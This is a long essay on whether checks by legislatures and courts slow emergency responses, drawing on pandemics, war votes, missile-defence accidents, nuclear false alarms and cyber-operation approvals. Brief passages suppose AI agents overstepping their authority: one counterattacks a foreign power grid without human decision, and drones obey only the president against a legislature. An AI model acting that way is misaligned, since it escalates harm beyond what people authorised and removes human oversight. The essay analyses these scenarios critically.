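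These studies provide no evidence that extra emergency powers reduce deaths. They also do not establish that such powers cause deaths, and if badly governed countries are the most likely to grant them, bad governance could hide a real benefit.

### Who acted first against COVID-19?

The pandemic allows a more direct comparison of speed, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt count 99 governments that had declared a state of emergency by 10 May 2020. Under the usual theory, which scholars often associate with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, legislatures and courts would then have deferred to the executive.

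In *The Bound Executive* (2020), Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries and found that checks on the executive often continued to operate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some courts insisted that governments follow the proper procedure for declaring an emergency, or weighed restrictions against public health. Others ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures supervised ministers and in many countries passed new laws, and regional and local governments resisted national policy. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* (2025) objects to counting local resistance as a useful check, because local governments also hold executive power and can threaten citizens or disobey the law themselves. The survey did not measure whether these checks increased or reduced deaths.

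Other research has produced conflicting findings on whether governments under tighter constraints acted later. *The value conflict between freedom and security* (2022) cites several studies in which democracies adopted restrictions more slowly than authoritarian governments did. Among the mostly wealthy OECD members, those with stronger democratic institutions also reacted more slowly. However, *COVID-19 and democracy*, a 2023 review, describes one study in which the most democratic countries had the shortest response times. In another, by Chiplunkar and Das, non-democracies had stricter rules before their first case, but democracies caught up within a week of their own first case and overtook them on health measures such as testing.

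A week's delay can matter in an epidemic. *Investigation of the Importance of Climatic Factors in COVID-19 Worldwide Intensity* (2020) found that countries that took measures one or two months before their first recorded case had a milder first wave than countries that waited until after that case. The strictness of the measures was only weakly related to the outcome. Confounding is likely too. A country that the virus reached late had more time to act before its first case, and its doctors could learn from Italy and China. Such a country would appear to have acted early and would have a milder first wave even if its early measures had no effect.

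Even if democracies lost lives by acting late, legislators or judges may not have caused the delay. *The value conflict between freedom and security* argues that democratic politicians hesitate because they stand for liberty and because voters may punish them for restrictions. A prime minister with unlimited emergency powers could hesitate for the same reasons. The studies measure when governments acted, and most do not distinguish leaders who were waiting for approval from those who did not want to act.

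*Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise* (Pozen and Scheppele, 2020) describes national executives that did far too little in response to the pandemic, and names the United States and Brazil. Locke and Hamilton wanted an executive that could act quickly, but a president who does not believe in the threat will not use that ability. Removing checks would not have helped in those cases, but a court or legislature that could order the government to act might have.

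*The Pandemic and Constitutionalism* (2022) reports Francis Fukuyama's view that the type of government did not explain which countries did well in the pandemic. He gave more weight to state capacity, public trust and the quality of leadership. If he is right, comparing constrained and unconstrained governments misses most of what determined how many people died.

### From floods to attacks

Even a perfect study of floods would leave doubts about war, terrorism and cyberattacks, because an enemy, unlike a flood, may respond to the government's plans if it learns them. Each extra person who reviews a plan could leak it, so review carries a risk in a security crisis that it lacks in a natural disaster.

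Pandemics and security crises also differ in who holds the necessary information. Ginsburg and Versteeg point out that a pandemic moves slowly, that knowledge about it is scattered, and that national leaders need local governments to carry out their policies. In a typical security crisis, the executive has more of the information and can act through its own forces. In 2020 they wrote that theories based on security crises are ill-suited to other emergencies, but *The Bound Executive*, the version published in 2021, says only that they may be. The same caution applies to using pandemics to predict security crises.

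These differences suggest that checks do more harm during an attack, but they may also prevent more harm. The public can count the dead after a flood, but a mistaken strike or detention can stay secret for years, and the officials responsible may never learn that they were wrong. Posner says that voters can judge the president by whether attacks happen. But voters can't learn from that how many innocent people the government detained or killed, and a year without attacks may have been just as quiet without the president's actions.

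The little direct evidence on security crises comes from Bjørnskov and Voigt, who also studied states of emergency after terrorist attacks. Governments became more repressive after declaring an emergency, and their countries then suffered more attacks. The same pattern appeared among countries with Western-style democratic constitutions and in a sample drawn mostly from North Africa and the Middle East. Repression may provoke terrorists. But governments are also more likely to declare an emergency when they expect further attacks, and if their intelligence is accurate, those attacks will often happen whatever they do.

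An attack by AI agents on the American electricity grid would share features of both a war and a pandemic. The attacker could adapt within seconds, so the case for speed and secrecy would be as strong as in war. But private companies own most of the equipment and know it best, so the information would be scattered, as it is in a pandemic. Even a president with no constraints would need those companies to explain which substations were safe to disconnect.

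## How long do legislatures and courts take?

Whether review is worth the wait depends on how long it takes. For major decisions, we can measure this from the dates that legislatures and courts record, though people who argue about emergencies often just assume an answer. The table below covers twelve cases. For a legislature, the time runs from the executive's request to the last vote, except in South Korea, where it starts with the president's declaration of martial law. For a court, it runs from the start of the case to the ruling.

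| Who decided what | Start | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress: war with Japan | 8 December 1941, 12:30 p.m. | Same day | Under an hour |
| US Congress: Gulf of Tonkin Resolution | 5 August 1964 | 7 August 1964 | 2 days |
| US Congress: force after the September 11 attacks | 12 September 2001 | 14 September 2001 | 2 days |
| US Congress: bank rescue | 19 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 14 days |
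| US Congress: CARES Act (pandemic relief) | 18 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 9 days |
| US Congress: aid to Ukraine | 20 October 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 186 days |
| South Korean National Assembly: ending martial law | 3 December 2024, about 10:25 p.m. | 4 December 2024, about 1 a.m. | About 2½ hours |
| US Supreme Court: steel seizure | 9 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 54 days |
| US Supreme Court: Pentagon Papers | 15 June 1971 | 30 June 1971 | 15 days |
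| South Korean Constitutional Court: removing the president | 14 December 2024 | 4 April 2025 | 111 days |
| Federal court in California: Anthropic | 9 March 2026 | 26 March (temporary), 27 August (final) | 17 days, 171 days |
| D.C. Circuit: Anthropic | 9 March 2026 | 8 April (temporary), 25 September (final) | 30 days, 200 days |

### War and near-unanimity

President Franklin Roosevelt learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor early in the afternoon of 7 December 1941 and dictated his request for a declaration of war at about five o'clock, according to the National Archives' *Joint Address to Congress Leading to a Declaration of War Against Japan*. He delivered it at 12:30 the next day. The Senate voted 21 minutes after he spoke and the House 12 minutes later (Lange, 2004). Nearly all the time between the attack and the vote passed before Roosevelt made his request to Congress. He had already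 ordered all measures for the country's defence, so the armed forces did not wait for the vote.

The day after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the White House sent congressional leaders a draft resolution on the use of force. Two days later the Senate passed a revised version by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. To save time, the leaders had skipped the committees and negotiated the text themselves. The draft would have let the president use force "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", against anyone and with no time limit. Key legislators objected and limited the authority to those behind the attacks and those who had harboured them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote the administration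 also asked for authority to use force inside the United States, and that he refused.

No one has identified any harm to the war effort from those two days. American air strikes on Afghanistan began on 7 October, more than three weeks after the vote. With more time, though, Congress might have written a better law. The House rejected a motion that would have led to presidential reports every 60 days, and the resolution has no end date. Government lawyers later cited the resolution to justify electronic surveillance without the surveillance court's approval, a use that few members probably had in mind when they voted.

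### Two rescues

On 19 September 2008, with credit markets failing, the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve asked congressional leaders for power to intervene. A three-page draft followed the next day. According to Murphy and Webel (2008), in *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*, the draft would have let the Treasury buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets and barred courts and agencies from reviewing the secretary's decisions. On 29 September the House rejected the bill by 228 to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points, then its largest one-day point drop, CNNMoney reported. After four days of lobbying and some added tax breaks, the bill gained 58 votes in the House and passed.

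Of the cases in the table, this one best supports the view that a legislature's hesitation does damage. The executive was still acting in the meantime, with the Federal Reserve lending heavily, but the Joint Economic Committee's *Financial Meltdown and Policy Response* (2008) describes those efforts as unable to revive the credit markets. It is harder to say how much damage the four days did. Shares also fell on the day the House approved the rescue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just*, so prices were responding to fear of a recession as well as to the vote.

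The Treasury then took until 28 October to pay out the first money, which it used to buy shares in banks. On 12 November it announced it was abandoning its original plan to buy mortgage-related assets. The law's first draft covered only mortgages and related securities. If Congress had enacted that draft overnight, the Treasury would probably have lacked the power to buy bank shares. A revised draft added other financial instruments one day later. The final law also allowed some court review and set up a special inspector general.

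The CARES Act of 2020 was much larger and took less time. On 18 March the administration estimated that its next economic package would cost $1.3 trillion (Dennis, Litvan and House, 2020, *Trump signs coronavirus relief package into law*). Nine days later Congress had passed one worth $2 trillion. Huge numbers of people lost their jobs during those days, with a record 3.28 million filing for unemployment benefits in the week to 21 March. But Congress had already passed two smaller pandemic laws that month (Crowell & Moring, 2020, *Summary of COVID-19 (Coronavirus) Stimulus Legislation*), and the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero. The first direct payments reached bank accounts around 11 April, so sending the money took longer than passing the law.

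### Six months for Ukraine

On 20 October 2023 President Biden asked Congress for $106 billion, including about $61 billion for Ukraine's defence. Republican senators wanted tighter border controls in return, but most of them then rejected the border deal their own negotiator had reached. The Senate passed the foreign aid without the border measures on 13 February 2024, by 70 votes to 29.

The House did not vote for another 67 days. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, controlled the agenda. Most of his party opposed the aid, and a single member could force a vote on removing him. He allowed a vote on 20 April, and the aid to Ukraine passed by 311 to 112. The Senate approved it three days later, and Biden signed it into law on 24 April.

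In this case the executive could not act first. The Pentagon announced a package of weapons on 27 December and did not announce another until March, when it funded one with $300 million in savings on contracts. Ukrainian gunners rationed shells, and Russia took the town of Avdiivka in February. General Christopher Cavoli, the American commander in Europe, told the House in April that Russia was firing five shells for every Ukrainian one and that the ratio would reach ten to one within weeks.

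People very probably died because of this delay, although nobody can say how many. Ukraine was also short of soldiers, and the European Union had delivered only about half of the million shells it had promised by March. The executive also chose some of the wait. The Pentagon could still legally send more than $4 billion of weapons from its own stocks, but it held back because it had no money to replace them. That may have been prudent, but it means Congress did not cause the whole shortage. The Pentagon announced a $1 billion package within hours of Biden signing the bill.

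### The night in Seoul

At about 10:25 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television and accused the opposition of sympathising with North Korea. A military decree then banned political activity and imposed controls on the media. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it (The Korea Times, 2025). The assembly needed only 151 of its 300 members and no one else's approval, whereas the US Congress may have to override a veto.

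The assembly also needed its members in the room to vote, but police blocked the grounds and soldiers arrived by helicopter. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes members, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbing fences while crowds argued with the troops. At around 1 a.m. the assembly voted 190 to 0 against martial law, with 18 members of Yoon's party joining the vote, and Yoon lifted it at 4:30 a.m.

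The formal procedure was quick, but it would have been useless if the troops had followed orders. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had telephoned to demand that soldiers break down the door and drag the members out, and that he did not carry out the order, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. In the verdict translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who did their duties passively. A cordon of drones run by AI agents that obeyed only the president might have kept members from entering the building to vote, even though they still had the right to do so.

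### Agreement or procedure?

Across these cases, speed seems to depend more on agreement than on procedure. The same Congress, under the same rules, can pass a law in a day or take half a year. But this explanation could be circular, because the final vote is a poor measure of how much legislators agreed at the start. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 to 0 days after it had twice failed to bring the bill forward, so legislators reached that agreement during the nine days, not before them.

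Ukraine is a harder test, since large majorities in both houses were willing to vote for the aid more than two months before it passed. The Speaker, who decided when the House would vote, had not agreed to hold one. In a smaller example from 2019, the Senate passed a disaster relief bill by 85 to 8 while the House was away. Individual members blocked three attempts to pass it there by unanimous consent, and the House approved it by 354 to 58 only after the recess, eleven days after the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 Disaster Supplemental Appropriations*. Quick passage therefore requires agreement from everyone whom the procedures allow to stop a vote.

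Voting thresholds also affect how long a legislature takes. South Korea's National Assembly rejected martial law in two and a half hours but took eleven days to suspend President Yoon from office, because impeachment needed a two-thirds vote and most of his party boycotted the first attempt.

Legislators also hurry less when the need is less pressing. Congress enacted emergency funding four days after the disaster declaration for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but took three months after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the president's request for more money after Sandy took 38 days to arrive, and the federal disaster agency already had over $7 billion available when the storm struck, almost three times what it had before Katrina. That reserve made the delay less harmful.

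Twelve famous cases cannot establish an average delay or show how quickly Congress would answer a request about AI. Historians remember the dramatic votes, and a list of decisions leaves out requests that never got a decision. Biden had already asked for $24 billion for Ukraine in August 2023, but Congress dropped it from a stopgap budget. Counted from that request, the wait was more than eight months. The table also omits presidents who never asked because they expected to lose. All twelve decisions concern a law, an operation or a government order, rather than a single action such as one missile strike.

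### Who bears a court's delay

Courts are slower than a legislature whose members agree, but a lawsuit usually challenges something the executive has already done. The most important question is then whether that action stays in effect until the court rules.

In the steel case, the government held the mills for most of the litigation. On 29 April 1952, 20 days after the companies sued, Judge David Pine ordered it to return them, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day. The delay left President Truman's policy in place until the Supreme Court ruled. The ruling also did harm, because the workers then struck for more than seven weeks. Truman still refused to use the statute that could have postponed the strike, so the Court was not solely to blame.

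In June 1971 the New York Times began to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the government sued to stop it. Judges ordered the paper to pause while they considered the case, and the Supreme Court ruled for the press 15 days after the suit began. The government kept the Times from publishing for those two weeks without having proved that it was entitled to. The history did not stay secret during the delay, because the Washington Post and then other papers began to print parts of it. Justice John Harlan, dissenting, thought the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish" and that the justices had too little time to study the documents.

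Anthropic's two cases show both arrangements. The California judge suspended the government's measures after 17 days. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse Anthropic's emergency motion, and the exclusion stayed in force throughout. Whether the measures stayed in force mattered far more to both sides than the difference between 171 days and 200.

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon 111 days after the impeachment vote (The Korea Times, 2025). The delay was less dangerous because impeachment had already suspended his powers. His criminal case is taking longer. A court gave him a life sentence in February 2026, and the ruling on his appeal is due in January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

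### The Gulf of Tonkin

Congress can also act too quickly. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes. On 5 August he asked Congress for a resolution. It passed on 7 August, by 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The resolution allowed him to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks and prevent further aggression.

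The second attack never happened. Within hours, Captain John Herrick, the patrol's commander, warned that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and advised a complete evaluation before any further action. In a study that the National Security Agency declassified in 2005, agency historian Robert Hanyok examined the intercepted messages that had seemed to confirm the attack. He concluded that no attack had occurred and that agency staff had passed on the intercepts selectively. Most members of Congress also did not know that South Vietnamese boats, with American support, had been raiding the same coast.

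Congress could have spent a month on hearings about the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution without delaying any urgent defence. Johnson had carried out his air strikes before Congress voted, and the first American combat units did not land in Vietnam until March 1965. The resolution became the main legal authority for a war in which more than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died.

Hearings might not have prevented the war. Johnson's staff had drafted a resolution months earlier, and he might have found another occasion to use it. Legislators could also have held hearings for weeks without seeing Herrick's message, and extra time helps only if somebody uses it to examine the evidence. An AI system's mistaken report of an attack would be at least as hard to check from outside, and it would be more convincing if several agencies relied on the same model.

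### Delay inside the executive

On the morning of 11 September 2001 the government did not need approval from a legislature or court to respond to the hijacked aircraft, but there were still delays. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, traced them minute by minute. Under the procedure then in force, a request for fighters to follow a hijacked airliner had to pass from the aviation authority up to the defence secretary's office and back down to the air defence command. Controllers in Boston bypassed this procedure and telephoned the military directly, which gave air defence nine minutes' notice of the first plane, the most it got for any of the four.

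The last plane, United 93, is the clearest example. Hijackers seized it at 9:28, and the news reached the aviation authority's headquarters by 9:34. At 9:49 the authority's command centre told headquarters that somebody would soon have to decide whether to ask for fighters, but nobody at headquarters asked for them. The plane crashed at 10:03, after its passengers fought back, and the air defence sector responsible first heard of the hijacking at 10:07.

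On 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked aircraft between 10:10 and 10:15. The order reached the air defence sector at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. At about 10:30 Cheney had also approved an attack on an aircraft reported a few miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. The confusion would have made a justified order useless, but it may also have protected the helicopter's crew.

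The executive takes much longer to buy and approve technology. At a House hearing in July 2023, Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the AI company DataRobot warned that slow procurement could leave the Pentagon with obsolete AI tools, Defense News reported. The witnesses it quoted worked for companies that sell AI and had an interest in faster buying, but the Government Accountability Office, which does not, also found long delays. It reported in 2025 that major weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. AI software can be delivered faster. Project Maven gave analysts its first algorithms in December 2017, about eight months after it began. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of 30 days from a model's public release to military use.

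Congress contributes to this slower kind of delay because it writes many of the procurement rules and often passes budgets late. The Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency now scans government code with Mythos. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress finished six of the department's eight annual budgets from 2011 to 2018 after the new calendar year had begun, at least three months late. Until a budget passes, agencies normally run on stopgap funding that bars most new programmes. So although Congress can authorise a war in two days, it may hold up an AI defence for months in peacetime, when few people track such delays.

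## What can be checked when a decision must be made in seconds?

Congress's fastest war vote, in December 1941, came about half an hour after the president finished speaking. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, raised a hypothetical crisis that would allow only 90 seconds to respond. He asked whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. The two sides disagree about what the company answered.

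### The missile question

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the exchange and dated it to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told him that Dario Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's account "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language it had proposed allowed missile defence.

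Later accounts changed the details. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official described a single intercontinental missile and a meeting in January. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) in March that Anthropic had wanted a call "every time something happens", and that 20 people in the room could confirm it. In a podcast released the same week, he said Anthropic had granted one exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He complained there that he could not predict the exceptions needed over 20 years.

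Nobody has published a recording or minutes, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. In every account from a named person, Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence in some form. Michael's point about exceptions is stronger than his story about the telephone, because a contract that lists permitted emergencies will leave some out. But the Pentagon's own rules of engagement have the same problem.

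A call to a company, a judge or a congressional committee would be useless in 90 seconds, and officials might not even reach the president in time. Michael took the 90-second figure from Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with some of its weapons in orbit. AI in the shield might distinguish warheads from decoys and choose which interceptor to fire. Officials would have to decide beforehand what the system may shoot at, when its automatic mode may be on and who can switch it off. Others can check those rules, test whether the system follows them, and examine the record of what it did.

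The White House memorandum of June 2026 on national security AI tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or block its use. It also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action, but this does not require a person to approve an action first. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is less clear about a system that defends a whole country, because its exemption for defending bases and crewed ships does not obviously cover one.

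### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Navies accepted automatic defence decades ago. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx gun in 1980. It finds and tracks incoming missiles with its own radar and can fire without an order. Larger warships carry Aegis, a system that links the ship's radar to its missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, describes the Aegis settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In most settings, a sailor must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that meets conditions the captain has approved, unless someone stops it. The crew can also turn a switch that cuts the firing circuit.

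The US Army's Patriot system, which defends against both aircraft and missiles, shows how such an arrangement fails. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The operators checked for the coded signal that friendly aircraft send and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

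The British military inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to consult anyone with more information about the airspace.

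Ten days later another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. According to Scharre, the operators' screens falsely showed a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The commander didn't mean to fire, but the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a success because the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same war, more than 4,500 for each of those missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would still have produced about four false targets alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its targets would have been friendly aircraft. A setting designed for a mass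 missile attack was badly suited to a sky full of allied aircraft, and commanders could have seen that before the war began.

Requiring a person to make the decision may not prevent a fatal mistake. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on its captain's order, seven minutes after the plane took off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats told the captain that it was descending towards them.

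If nobody can check a shot as it happens, testing the system beforehand matters more. Hegseth wants that testing done faster too, and on 28 September 2026 he signed a memo on anti-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need, and officials should issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the Pentagon's older approval processes as historically lengthy, so some of this is overdue. Delay endangers soldiers on a base without a working defence. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send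 it to a task force, and that extra work may tempt a doubtful reviewer to approve.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Once officers had assessed the warning, the president might have ten minutes or less to launch a response before the warheads landed. The president alone decides, without needing the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary, and officers further down the chain confirm only that the order is authentic and lawful.

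Presidents have also delegated this authority in advance. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him, and his successors kept versions of that arrangement. The documents became public about 40 years later. Authority granted in advance can therefore avoid delay, but it can also escape scrutiny if those who grant it keep the conditions secret.

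The false alarms of the Cold War show why those minutes mattered. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data and found no missiles, about six minutes after the alarm. The alarm came from a training scenario that had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles twice in four days, and bomber crews started their engines.

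On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

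The American officers had a few minutes to consult independent sensors. Petrov had less evidence and relied more on judgement. An automatic response to the first warning would have used neither independent sensors nor human judgement. AI could help by comparing sensors faster, which would leave the president more of the ten minutes. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and that AI could improve how they process and verify the information. But AI could also do harm by giving the president bad advice, even if the president still made the decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports a war game at King's College London in which many leading language models quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons.

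The US position is that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* calls modest progress. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. In February 2026 a senior defence official told the Washington Post that Pentagon policy was still for a person to make every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and that no one was considering handing that decision to AI.

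Four months later Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum whose companion framework had banned removing human control. The public text of its replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex may. No public evidence suggests that the policy of human control has changed, but it now rests mostly on statements, which a president could abandon without anyone's approval.

### From presidential approval to delegated cyber operations

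The United States has used two systems for approving military cyber operations, which can be compared. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity* reports that Barack Obama signed the secret Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012 and that Edward Snowden leaked it the following June. Under the Obama-era process, the military needed the president's approval for offensive and defensive cyber operations outside US networks. In August 2018, Donald Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified.

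Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, says in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that the new system lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. According to Lawfare, the delegation covers actions that fall short of a use of force and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. Military lawyers still review proposed operations, asking what the target system does, how the attack will affect it, and whether civilians or public services will suffer.

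Officials say the change made a great difference, but they give few figures. *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (C4ISRNET, 2019) quotes a senior defence official who claimed he could count the operations of the previous eight to ten years on "less than two fingers". He said the new process had produced more in a few months, but would not say how many. If the old total was one, two new operations would make that true. He can hardly have meant the whole government, since US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone, according to budget documents leaked by Snowden.

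In April 2025 the acting head of Cyber Command, William Hartman, told senators that NSPM-13 had increased its "ability to execute cyber operations tenfold". He gave no starting figure, and he was describing ability, not the number of operations carried out. Other things changed at the same time. A 2018 law removed a legal obstacle to secret military operations in cyberspace, and Cyber Command gained experienced staff. A White House official called the new process much quicker in CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, but nobody has published approval times for either system. Delegation very probably increased the number of operations, but the public evidence cannot show by how much, or whether the extra operations made the country safer.

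Some delay remained after the reform. In DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?* (2025), a former military cyber official said that Cyber Command works around the clock while most civilian officials at other agencies go home, so if it needs to coordinate a target at night or on a weekend, it must break the framework or wait for them. A night shift at those agencies would shorten the wait and still let each agency take part in the decision.

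In 2018, people argued about whether looser approval would start conflicts. In *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, Borghard thought the fears of escalation might be overblown. A mock memo to the president in The Cipher Brief recommended the change only with conditions, because otherwise the Pentagon "might just drag you into more unwanted fights". No operation under NSPM-13 is publicly known to have started a conflict. Congress could not easily judge the risk at first because it did not see the memorandum for over a year. MeriTalk reported that one member was more confident after reading it that the necessary checks were in place.

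The same administration demands more of private companies. In August 2026 Trump created a programme for vetted firms to disrupt foreign cybercriminals. Government directors must review every operation and approve it in writing, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026). That is sensible when waiting a few days does little harm, but it would be too slow to stop an attack already moving through a power grid.

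### A counterattack before breakfast

Rozenshtein imagines what could happen if authority were delegated to AI agents. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the US east coast's electricity grid. Cyber Command's AI detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and puts the chance that it is reconnaissance for a future attack at 99.7 per cent. In less than a second it rejects blocking the intruder as only a temporary fix and chooses a counterattack, under authority granted in advance. Three minutes after the probe, Cyber Command's AI has taken the other country's air defences offline, compromised its military communications and destabilised its power grids. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president hears at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from CNN.

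The foreign government would see its air defences fail without warning, which is what it would expect just before an air raid. It might fire back within minutes, and the two countries could be at war before an elected official in Washington had decided anything. Ney notes that a state targeted by a cyber operation may consider it a use of force even when American lawyers do not.

NSPM-13, as Lawfare describes it, would not cover this counterattack, because wrecking a country's power supply is well above the reported limit. Somebody would first have to write a broader delegation. Lawyers, senior officials and congressional committees could check that document, and they would have months to read it.

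The scenario also combines two actions that need different rules, blocking an intruder and counterattacking. Blocking has to happen fast, and a mistaken block does little harm because an engineer can restore the connection. Rozenshtein reports that the federal cybersecurity agency's automated systems already block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year, or over 30 a second. People could not approve each of these blocks and do not need to. A counterattack is far more dangerous and much less urgent. In the story the intruder is only scouting, so a temporary block would have given the officer time to wake the president. In the earlier calculation of when review is worth the delay, a mistake that could start a war justified days of waiting.

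A figure of 99.7 per cent should not change that, because a system with that accuracy would still be wrong three times in every thousand such alerts. The estimate also concerns the intruder's intent and may be little evidence of the intruder's identity. An attacker could route the probe through a third country's computers and cause the American system to strike the wrong state.

### When a person only approves

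Many proposals for fast systems require a person to approve each action. At a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of members of Congress, witnesses doubted that this is enough. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She said AI had cut the time for decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in a statistical system's input can produce very different outputs, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct why.

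Experiments partly support the witnesses. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in simulated drone missions. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The volunteers were not trained soldiers, and the task was designed to leave them unsure, so the result doesn't show how often a professional would give way. But the Patriot operators were professionals, and their training had also pushed them to defer to the machine.

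Knowing more about AI seems to help people avoid relying on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system, advice from a human analyst, or no advice. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. The finding fits Chapa's request for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems.

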